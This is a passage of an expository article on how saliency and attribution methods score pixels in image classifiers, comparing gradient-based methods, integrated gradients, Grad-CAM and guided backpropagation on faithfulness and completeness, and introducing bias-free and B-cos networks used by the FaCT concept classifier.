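# Showing where a neural network sees a concept: exact sums of pixel contributions and the faithfulness of saliency maps

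## What pixel explanations and concept explanations claim

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a score for each label in a fixed list. Training, rather than a person, sets the millions of numbers inside the network, so a correct label doesn't show what in the photograph led to it. Researchers in explainability, also called interpretability, try to identify what did. For image classifiers, they usually produce a copy of the photograph with colour over the pixels that mattered.

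When a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a school bus, a user may want to know where in the image the evidence lies, on the bus or on the road and trees around it. The user may instead want to know which patterns the network used, such as wheels, yellow paint, a row of windows, or some texture without an everyday name. A map that highlights the front half of the bus answers only the first question, because wheels, paint and windows are all there and the map could look the same whichever of them the network used. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), which opens with the example of a school bus, presents a classifier designed to answer both questions.

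### From pixels to a score

The network receives the photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The forward pass is the calculation that carries those numbers through a series of layers to the scores. A conventional layer multiplies its inputs by weights, which are numbers that training has set, and adds up the products. It then adds a constant, the bias, and replaces any negative result with zero. This last step is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit. With input $x$, weights $W$ and biases $b$, the layer computes

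$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b).$$

A single ReLU unit has two inputs, weights 2 and −1, and bias 0.5. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 + 0.5 = 5.5. Inputs of 1 and 3 give 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. In the first case, 0.5 of the output comes from the bias, so the contributions of the two inputs add up to the full output only if a rule divides the bias between them. In the second case, the unit is off, so a small change to either input doesn't affect the output.

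Many layers keep the layout of the image. They output a feature map, a grid with one list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each position in the image. The last layer gives each class a logit, a raw score that a final step converts into a probability. Explanations usually concern the logit because a class's probability also changes when other classes' scores change.

The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes as that pixel's value changes slightly. It measures sensitivity rather than the pixel's share of the score. In the unit above, with inputs 3 and 1, the gradient for the first input is 2, but that input adds 6 to the total. A saliency map scores pixels by importance, usually using such gradients.

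### Concepts, attributions and two sums

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts. It need not have a name. Inside an image classifier, a concept is a single network unit, or a direction (a fixed mixture of the numbers in an activation vector), that responds to a recurring pattern. A direction is often the better candidate because a single unit may respond to several unrelated things.

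Parchami-Araghi and colleagues explained the idea in plain words to volunteers in a user study. Their instructions mention colours, stripes, eyes, windows and sand on a beach. They also include a set of photographs in which the shared concept at first seems to be the colour black, but is not, because a concept for black would have highlighted the whole black region. The viewer here relies partly on the pixel map to name the concept, so a wrong map could easily lead to a wrong name.

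Attribution divides one output among the things that went into it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a taxonomy of such methods, distinguishes attribution from explanation, which also covers examples and counterfactuals, and from interpretability, which is a property of the model itself. An attribution map displays an attribution on the image by giving each pixel a number, shown as a colour. Saliency maps are attribution maps in this sense, though their numbers need not sum to any particular quantity.

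The FaCT classifier rests on two equations in which the numbers do add up:

$$\text{logit of a class} = \sum_{\text{concepts}} \text{concept contribution}$$

$$\text{concept activation} = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \text{pixel contribution}$$

The first equation concerns which patterns the network used. In the opening figure of the *FaCT* paper, a concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the school bus logit. The second equation concerns where a pattern appears in the image. The activation of a wheel concept, for example, is its response to the photograph summed over all positions, and the equation splits that total into one amount per pixel. Colouring each pixel by its amount produces a heatmap for the wheel concept alone.

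A concept's contribution to a logit depends on the class as well as on the concept's activation. A wheel concept may respond strongly to the bus and still add nothing to the logit for "tennis ball", or lower it, because the later layers weight the concept differently for each class. A bright wheel heatmap shows where the concept's response came from, but the first equation is needed to tell whether that response mattered for the label.

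Explanations can also be either post-hoc or built-in. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that runs on a trained network. Saliency maps and many concept methods are post-hoc. CRAFT, for example, factorises a trained network's activations into concepts, but the network does not use those concepts to compute its logits, so a further procedure has to estimate how much each one mattered. A built-in explanation shows quantities that are part of the forward pass. Concept bottleneck models provide built-in explanations by routing every prediction through concepts that people chose in advance. FaCT's explanations are also built-in, but it learns its concepts from data.

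Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise against trusting a built-in explanation just because of its design. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same tests as any post-hoc method. Their cautionary example is attention, the mechanism by which language models weight some words more than others. Researchers had regarded attention weights as a ready-made explanation until later work cast doubt on that view.

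### Faithful, convincing, on target, complete

Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, and most later work depends on this distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. A map that colours the wheels and windows of the bus and leaves the sky dark is plausible, since a person would point to the same parts, but it is unfaithful if the network relied on the asphalt.

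Jacovi and Goldberg use an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to show that a gain in users' performance is no evidence of faithfulness. The system marks random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon do better with this system than without it, because they would trust the answers that came with sensible-looking highlights, yet the highlights have no connection to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude human judgement of an explanation's quality from any test of faithfulness, arguing that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

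This argument is slightly too general, because researchers can sometimes set up an experiment in which they know what the model uses. They can plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether the explanation marks it. Sarpong and Commey recommend such a protocol for text classifiers. The warning about plausibility still applies, because this knowledge comes from the experiment rather than from how convincing a heatmap looks.

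Localisation is how well the highlighted pixels fall on the object. The "pointing game" checks whether the highest-scored pixel is inside a box that annotators drew around the object. Other measures compute the overlap between the highlighted area and the annotated one. All of these measures score a map by how well it matches people's judgement of where the evidence should be. If a classifier recognises school buses partly by the road, a faithful map has to highlight the road, which lowers its score. A map can also overlap perfectly with the annotation and still be unfaithful, as Sarpong and Commey point out.

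Completeness is a matter of arithmetic. For an input $x$ with logit $f(x)$, and contributions $\phi_i$ for each pixel $i$, it requires

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Here $x'$ is the baseline, a reference image, such as a blurred or uniformly grey one, that represents missing evidence. If the baseline's logit is zero, the contributions add up to the logit. The condition fixes the total but not how it is divided among the pixels. A procedure that assigned the whole school bus logit to the top-left pixel would be complete, and so would one that gave every pixel an equal share.

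More reasonable procedures can also disagree while each remains complete. Sarpong and Commey use the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. Integrated Gradients, a method that accumulates gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input, gives each variable ½ if the baseline is (0, 0):

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

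With the baseline (1, 0), only the second variable changes along the line, and the division becomes 0 and 1. Both divisions are correct for their own comparison. The difficulty comes from the function, in which neither variable has any effect without the other. But Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who use heatmaps as explanations generally assume that different parts of the input contribute independently. Wheels and yellow paint may well interact as $x_1$ and $x_2$ do.

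### Several measures under one name

Sarpong and Commey trace disagreements like this to five choices behind attribution methods: what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to use, which path to take from the baseline to the input, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity to pass backwards through the layers. They conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions. Their taxonomy covers post-hoc methods and excludes inherently interpretable networks, so it leaves open whether the conclusion applies to an exact sum built into the network.

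The same survey lists several non-equivalent ways to measure faithfulness. One is to remove the highest-scored features and record how far the prediction falls, as deletion tests do. Another, "functional faithfulness", checks whether the contributions add up to the required total. A method that is complete by construction always passes this check, so a pass is no evidence that it divided the total well. The survey also credits a causal notion to Jacovi and Goldberg, but their 2020 paper offers working assumptions rather than a formal causal definition. One of these assumptions is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The survey treats randomisation tests, which check that an explanation changes when the model's weights or training labels become random, as a necessary condition only.

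Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, sort eight criteria into three groups. Under correspondence, the scores should predict or track what happens when the input changes. An example is infidelity,

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(a \cdot I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\right)^2\right],$$

where $I$ is a random alteration of the image and $a$ holds one score per pixel. The formula compares the change that the scores predict with the change that occurs, and lower values are better. The scores here act as slopes, to be multiplied by a change in pixel value, and so they are not yet shares of a logit. Under dependence, disturbing the highlighted features should move the output. "Comprehensiveness" measures how much the output drops when they are gone. Under retained support, the highlighted features should hold the output up by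 themselves, and "sufficiency" measures how much is lost when only they remain.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each rank two explanations of the same output in the opposite order from the others. A made-up case shows how this happens for two of them. Suppose that blanking out parts of the bus gives these scores:

| Parts left visible | Score for "school bus" |
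|---|---|
| Wheels, paint and windows | 1.0 |
| Paint and windows | 0.9 |
| Wheels and windows | 0.5 |
| Wheels only | 0.5 |
| Paint only | 0.2 |

One explanation highlights the wheels and another highlights the paint. Removing the wheels lowers the network's score by 0.1, while removing the paint lowers it by 0.5, so the paint explanation does better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only the wheels lowers the score by 0.5, while keeping only the paint lowers it by 0.8, so the wheels explanation does better on sufficiency. The two measures disagree because the paint has a large effect alongside the windows and very little alone, not because of measurement error.

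Shanklin and colleagues attribute the conflict to ambiguity in the explanations themselves. One person can read a set of pixel scores as a prediction of what would happen if the pixels changed, another as a ranking, and a third as a way of picking out the top few, and each reading needs a different test. One remedy is to include the test in the definition of faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a 2026 paper, calls an attribution faithful only relative to a stated family of interventions and a tolerance. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions within that tolerance, and the model's training must have covered the altered states.

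On another reading of the two FaCT equations, the amounts in the map are the ones the layers combined to produce this number for this photograph. This reading describes arithmetic the network has already done, and it does not obviously imply anything about what the network would do if the wheels were painted over. When can someone read a coloured map as a report of the computation?

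## How saliency methods score pixels, and where the scores part from the computation

Most saliency maps start from the gradient of the class logit. Backpropagation, a procedure that training also relies on, computes it by working back from the logit to the pixels: it multiplies the rates of change along each route from a pixel to the logit and adds up the routes. For a logit $f(x)$ and a pixel value $x_i$, the result is

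$$g_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

A single backward pass gives this number for every pixel, so the map takes little compute. A colour pixel has three values and therefore three gradients. The classic map keeps the largest absolute value of the three, as described by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. This discards the sign, so a pixel that would raise the school bus logit if it became brighter looks the same as one that would lower it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give a reason for this in *SmoothGrad*. A ball tends to have positive gradients if it is white on a dark background and negative ones if it is dark on a bright background, so the sign depends as much on the ball's contrast with the background as on whether the ball is evidence.

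### Sensitivity and contribution

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a formula that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2.$$

The gradients, 1.05 and 10, are the right numbers for deciding where to put the next euro. But if someone has put 100,000 euros into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 euros to the total and the second 10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the gradients local attributions and the contributions global attributions.

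Multiplying each gradient by its input turns the local answer into the global one:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For the investments, these products add up to the predicted capital. For images, Smilkov and colleagues point out that a pixel with value 0 always scores 0. If 0 encodes black, the map for a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. They also warn that the photograph's edges show up in the product, which makes the map look sharper even where the gradients have no edges.

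Neural networks also bend, which the investment formula does not. The standard example comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though the only input produced the entire rise. Researchers call this saturation. A bus classifier would behave the same way if three or four windows were enough to bring some unit to its maximum. Dimming any one window slightly would then leave the logit unchanged, and the windows would be dark in the map.

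### The bias that no pixel carries

Gradient times input can also give too much credit. Take a single unit with a bias of −3:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 3).$$

At (2, 1) the output is 4 + 1 − 3 = 2. The gradients are 2 and 1, so gradient times input gives 4 and 1, which add up to 5. The output is 3 lower because of the bias of −3, which does not appear on the map because it does not belong to any pixel.

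Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that this accounts for the whole gap in any ReLU network, however deep. With $b_j$ standing for the bias of unit $j$,

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}.$$

In the example, the second sum is 1 × (−3). In a network without biases, this sum is zero and gradient times input is complete. Ordinary image classifiers have biases throughout, and the stored averages in their normalisation layers act as further biases. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these hidden biases are often much larger than the explicit ones, so gradient times input can miss a large part of the logit.

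Srinivas and Fleuret propose reporting the bias terms along with the pixel terms. A unit in a convolutional layer repeats across the image, so each of its bias terms has a position and can go on a map. For the saturated function above, their method attributes the whole output to the constant 1 at the front and nothing to $x$. The terms sum exactly to the output, but this may not help someone who wants to know which pixels mattered. Their final heatmap, FullGrad, takes absolute values and rescales each layer's map before adding the maps together, so its values no longer sum to the output.

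### Integrated gradients and its starting point

Sundararajan and colleagues treat saturation as a defect that an attribution method must not have. They require that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets some credit. Integrated gradients meets the requirement by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

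For the saturated function with baseline 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full output. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over points on the path, and Sundararajan and colleagues report using 20 to 300 gradient calculations. With too few points, the saturation problem returns, as Sarpong and Commey note, and a single point at $x = 2$ would again give a score of 0.

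Along the path from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the unit with the bias is off for the first 60% and on for the last 40%, so the scores are 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which add up to the correct 2. In effect, the method splits the missing 3 from the bias between the two inputs in proportion to their products. From a baseline of (2, 0), where the output is already 1, the scores are 0 and 1.

For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline, because most networks give it a logit near zero. The factor $(x_i - x_i')$ then makes every black pixel score 0, regardless of how the network used it. For example, the black tyres of a school bus could decide the classification and still be missing from the map.

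The straight path used by integrated gradients is also a choice, and a different choice can change the scores. At (1, 3), the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ equals 1. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives all of it to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input along the whole path. A rival method switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, averages the results over every possible order, and gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that treats interchangeable inputs alike, but they concede that preferring one of these two answers is "somewhat subjective".

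An example from Srinivas and Fleuret shows a less obvious difficulty. Their function is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. The three points below are all in the second region, and the baseline is (0, 0).

| Input | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The same linear formula applies at all three points, and it weights $x_1$ three times as heavily as $x_2$. The scores still rank the inputs in three different ways, because each path begins in the region where $x_2$ has the larger weight. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable, because in general no map with one number per input can both account for the output and depend only on the linear formula that applies around the input point. A linear formula with $D$ inputs has $D$ weights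 and a constant, one more number than the map contains.

In this example, integrated gradients correctly describes how the output would change along the path from the baseline to the image. But the scores come largely from gradients at dozens of darker copies of the photograph, so the map is not a record of the network's forward pass on the photograph itself.

Sundararajan and colleagues also require identical attributions for two networks that give the same output for every input. Gradients and integrated gradients meet this condition because they depend only on the function a network computes, not on how its layers compute it. This is useful to someone who cares about behaviour, but it means that neither method can show which internal steps a given network took to reach its logits. That limitation would be harmless if models with the same predictions reasoned alike, but this is only a working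 assumption from Jacovi and Goldberg.

### Averaging over noise and over positions

Raw gradient maps look speckled. To find out why, Smilkov and colleagues added noise to a photograph, in an amount too small for a person to see, and followed the gradients of a single pixel as the noise grew. The network classified every version correctly, yet the gradients swung widely. They concluded that a gradient at one exact point is less informative than an average over its surroundings. SmoothGrad computes that average from $n$ noisy copies of the image:

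$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} g(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies changed little. The evidence for the method was mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and found the smoothed maps more coherent, which supports the maps' plausibility but is little evidence of their faithfulness. They acknowledged that the speckle could accurately reflect what the network does. Averaging also does not fix saturation. In the example above, a copy has a nonzero gradient only if the noise pushes $x$ from 2 to below 1.

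Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, leaves the pixels and works on the feature map of the last convolutional layer. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the $k$-th number in the activation vector at position $(i, j)$, and $Z$ for the number of positions. The method first averages the gradient for each $k$ over all positions, and then uses the averages as weights:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij} \Big).$$

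For VGG-16, a widely used classifier, the result is a grid of 14 × 14 cells, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph. The map is coarse, but it changes with the class. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog.

In one kind of network, a map of this sort is an exact sum. If the network averages the last feature map over all positions and then computes each logit as a weighted sum with weights $w_k$, reordering the sums gives

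$$f = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij},$$

so the position scores average to the logit. This is class activation mapping (CAM), the older method that Grad-CAM generalises. In other networks the averaged gradients only approximate what the later layers do. Grad-CAM's final ReLU also deletes every position with a negative score. Selvaraju and colleagues justify the deletion by saying that negative positions probably belong to other classes, and by the worse localisation they found without it. Better localisation has no bearing on whether the deleted evidence was part of the computation. A stretch of road that lowered the school bus logit would vanish from the map.

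### Altered backward rules

The methods so far use true gradients, even when they average or multiply them. Guided backpropagation changes the gradient itself. Let $y$ be the input to a ReLU in the forward pass and $R$ the signal that arrives from the layers above in the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation sends $R$ on if the unit was on, meaning $y > 0$, and otherwise sends 0. Guided backpropagation sends $R$ on only if $R$ is positive as well:

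$$T_{\text{gradient}} = R \cdot \mathbf{1}[y > 0], \qquad T_{\text{guided}} = R \cdot \mathbf{1}[y > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0].$$

The older DeconvNet method uses only the condition on $R$. Guided backpropagation became popular because its maps show clean outlines of eyes, ears and fur, while plain gradient maps are speckled.

Suppose a small network has two hidden units that both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and its output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0, and for positive $x$ the gradient is 1 − 1 = 0. Guided backpropagation drops the −1 and returns 1, so it assigns importance to an input that has no effect on the output. Cancellation is rarely this complete in a real classifier, but guided backpropagation still discards evidence against a class at every layer, so the final scores are no longer gradients of the output.

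Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why the maps look so good regardless. They consider a small convolutional network with random weights, which has not learned any classes, and prove that with enough filters guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image. Each filter is applied to a small patch of the image and is active if the dot product of its weights and the patch is positive. The active filters therefore share a small component in the direction of the patch. Guided backpropagation adds these filters with only positive coefficients, so their random parts cancel and the patch remains. The true gradient adds the same filters with coefficients of both signs, so the shared component cancels too, leaving noise that fairly reflects the network's random weights.

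The theorem covers networks with random weights. For trained networks, Nie and colleagues give an approximate argument that guided backpropagation recovers part of the image, mainly the patches with edges and other patterns that the trained filters let through, and that this part is nearly the same for every class. Their experiments on a trained VGG-16 are consistent with this. For each of 10,000 images, they drew maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the maps, which was much larger for plain gradients than for guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided map hardly changed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that guided maps barely change when the network's weights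 are made random, and that they resemble the output of an edge detector.

The problem extends beyond guided backpropagation. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested eight methods with altered backward rules and found that the maps of all but one, DeepLIFT, ignored the weights of the later layers. Several of the methods, including a common form of layer-wise relevance propagation, do this because they pass back only positive shares of credit. Multiplying these shares over many layers mixes the credit until its origin hardly matters. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit sends two-thirds of its credit straight down and one-third across. Credit that starts entirely with the first unit is split 0.67 to 0.33 after one layer and 0.502 to 0.498 after five. Credit that starts with the second unit is split 0.498 to 0.502 after five. If the two units stood for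 the classes "cat" and "dog", their maps would be almost identical.

Negative numbers prevent this by preserving differences. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative credit influence each other as it passes them back through the network. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT failed like the others, which supports their explanation. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM do not have the problem. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed because the standard datasets usually show one object per image, so nobody compares the map for the cat with the map for the dog, and because a strange map is easy to blame on the network.

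Guided Grad-CAM multiplies an enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation map, which makes the result both sharp and specific to a class. In an example for "tiger cat" from Selvaraju and colleagues, the cat's stripes stand out, and they take this to show that stripes matter for recognising this kind of cat. The theory of Nie and colleagues suggests instead that Grad-CAM selects the region and guided backpropagation fills in whatever edges are there. The stripes would then probably appear even if the network had relied on the cat's ears.

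*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends maps of this kind, pointing out that they have helped to expose spurious correlations. It argues that the maps represent the input information used in the decision rather than scores of the inputs. This may well be the best description of what they display, but it implies that they do not divide a logit among pixels.

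For a ReLU network, and before anyone takes absolute values or rescales the colours, the scores of the seven methods add up as follows:

| Method | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The rate at which the logit would change if all pixel values rose together |
| SmoothGrad | The average of that rate over the noisy copies |
| Gradient times input | The logit minus the bias terms |
| Integrated gradients | The logit minus the baseline's logit |
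| Grad-CAM | No fixed quantity, except in CAM networks before the final ReLU |
| Guided backpropagation | No fixed quantity |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No fixed quantity |

### Shifted encodings and small changes to the image

Storing black as 0 or as −1 is a convention. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) used this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* to build pairs of networks that ought to have the same explanations. The first network takes images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The second takes the same images with values from −1 to 0, and a change to its first-layer biases exactly cancels the shift. The two networks have the same weights otherwise and produce the same outputs.

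The gradient and guided backpropagation maps were identical for the two networks, while gradient times input gave different maps. The unit with the bias of −3 shows how. Lowering both inputs by 1 turns (2, 1) into (1, 0), and the bias has to become 0 to compensate:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2 \cdot 2 + 1 - 3) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 \cdot 1 + 0 + 0) = 2.$$

Gradient times input gives (4, 1) before the shift and (2, 0) after it. The shifted version has no bias, so its scores add up exactly to the output. Completeness still does not determine how much credit the second input deserves, because that depends on which value is encoded as zero.

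Whether integrated gradients passed depended on the baseline. A black image gave matching maps, because the value for black shifts with the encoding. An image of all zeros gave different maps, because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. When Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixels by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, the black baseline failed too. They also designed a shift from a drawing of a cat to make the cat appear in the gradient times input map of a digit. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method it averaged.

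Kindermans and colleagues call the changed maps incorrect. That is a strong word for gradient times input, which measures contributions relative to zero, so its map changes when zero represents something else. But a user who sees only the heatmap can't tell what zero represented, and the drawing of the cat shows how much the map can depend on it.

Researchers have built attacks that alter a photograph so slightly that it looks the same and keeps its label, but its saliency map changes substantially. Many studies count this against the saliency method, and score methods by how little their maps change under small perturbations. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Robustness* that such scores may measure the network instead. If a tiny change to the image greatly changes what the network computes, a faithful map should change too.

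They added random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel to copies of an image, and the network misclassified about half of them. At 0.06, it misclassified 85%. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.04, it classified only about 25 of 1,000 copies correctly. Comparing saliency maps across such copies therefore measures the classifier's instability along with the saliency method's.

Kiourti and colleagues therefore count two images as similar only if the network's logit is similar as well. With $F_y$ for the logit of the predicted class, they require

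$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \|x - \tilde{x}\|_2 \le \rho,$$

and they measure the average distance between the map of $x$ and the maps of its similar images. To find those images, they train a small generative network separately for each photograph. They then compared well-trained and deliberately undertrained classifiers on digits, on small colour photographs and on chest X-rays. Under an older robustness score the ranking of the methods depended on the classifier. Integrated gradients, for instance, came last for the good classifier of colour photographs and fourth for the poor one. Under the new score the ranking stayed the same.

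The argument about what to compare is sound, but the measure built on it is loose. The experiments allowed the logit to differ by as much as 5, so the output was not really constant. Two images can also produce the same logit from different evidence, such as the wheels in one and the windows in the other, and a faithful map should then differ between them. Stability is also weak evidence that a method is good, since a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable. Kiourti and colleagues found a hint of this in their own results, where SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity. They measured fidelity as the correlation between the scores of a set of pixels and the drop in the logit when those pixels are replaced. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were among the less stable methods and had higher fidelity.

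Sarpong and Commey trace most attribution failures to a mismatch between what the user wants to know and what the method measures. This fits saturation and the choice of baseline well, since a gradient correctly measures the effect of tiny changes, and integrated gradients correctly adds up the effects of changes along a path. It fits guided backpropagation less well, because its inventors changed the backpropagation rule to get cleaner pictures, and others had to work out afterwards what the pictures showed.

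In their survey, Barez and colleagues rate attribution methods as useful for triage, debugging and initial auditing. A map that highlights a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray gives an engineer a good reason to look further, even if its scores have no meaningful total. Barez and colleagues consider the methods insufficient on their own for explaining the internal computation, because a saliency map can mark influential pixels without showing how the network represents them in its activations or uses them from layer to layer.

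## Networks whose output is an exact weighted sum of pixels

In a ReLU network, gradient times input, summed over all pixels, differs from the logit by exactly the contribution of the bias terms. Removing the biases from the network therefore makes the sum exact without changing the saliency method. B-cos networks, which FaCT uses, combine the removal of biases with a new type of layer whose units respond strongly only when the input resembles their weights.

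### ReLU as a mask

A function is dynamic-linear if it equals a matrix times its input, where the matrix may itself depend on the input. In the notation of Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, who build such networks for molecules and other graphs,

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x.$$

A ReLU either passes a number on or replaces it with 0, which amounts to multiplying it by 1 or by 0. A ReLU layer without biases therefore computes

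$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx) = M(x)\,W x,$$

where the mask $M(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Suppose a small network has two hidden units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 2x_2)$, and its output is the first plus four times the second. At (3, 1) only the first unit is on, and the network reduces to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

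The inputs contribute 6 and −1, and the output is 5. At (1, 3) only the second unit is on. The matrix becomes (−4, 8), the contributions are −4 and 24, and the output is 20.

Deeper networks have one mask per layer, so for a given photograph the whole network is still a single matrix $W(x)$, with a row for each class. A small enough change to the photograph leaves every mask unchanged, so $W(x)$ is also the gradient. Gradient times input therefore adds up exactly to the output in a bias-free ReLU network.

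Deleting the biases can reduce accuracy, however. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, compared standard classifiers with versions without biases, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points for ResNet-18 and by 7.3 points, from 77.4% to 70.1%, for ResNet-101. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) note in *B-cosification* that even without biases, the matrix $W(x)$ often means little to a person looking at it.

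### The B-cos transform

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, tried to make the matrix readable by changing what each unit computes. An ordinary unit without a bias multiplies its weights by its inputs and adds up the products, which is the same as

$$w \cdot x = \|w\|\,\|x\|\cos(w, x).$$

The cosine is 1 if the weights and the input point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Böhle and colleagues fixed the length of the weight vector at 1, which the hat in $\hat w$ indicates, and raised the cosine to a power B while keeping its sign:

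$$f(x) = \|x\|\,|\cos(\hat w, x)|^{B}\,\mathrm{sgn}(\cos(\hat w, x)).$$

The sign of a nonzero number $c$ is $c/|c|$, and $\|x\|\cos(\hat w, x)$ is just $\hat w \cdot x$, so

$$f(x) = (\hat w \cdot x)\,|\cos(\hat w, x)|^{B-1}.$$

With B = 1, the unit is linear. With B = 2, the usual choice for images, an input at 60° to the weights produces an output of $\|x\|/4$ instead of $\|x\|/2$. The unit's maximum output is $\|x\|$, which it reaches only if the input points in the same direction as the weights.

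A high output is evidence of alignment only if it is high relative to the input's length. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, which extends the design to image generators, gives a looser rule that, for large B, an output far from 0 implies a cosine near 1.

The rule in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) fails for long inputs. With B = 2, an input of length 100 at 60° to the weight vector gives an output of 25, while a perfectly aligned input of length 5 gives 5.

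To see how the layers collapse, group the cosine factor with the weights instead of with the output. A layer is then a matrix $\tilde W(x)$ times its input, where each row is one unit's $\hat w$ multiplied by that unit's $|\cos|^{B-1}$. Write $a_j$ for the input to layer $j$, so that $a_1 = x$. A network of $L$ layers computes

$$f(x) = \tilde W_L(a_L)\cdots \tilde W_2(a_2)\,\tilde W_1(a_1)\,x = \tilde W(x)\,x.$$

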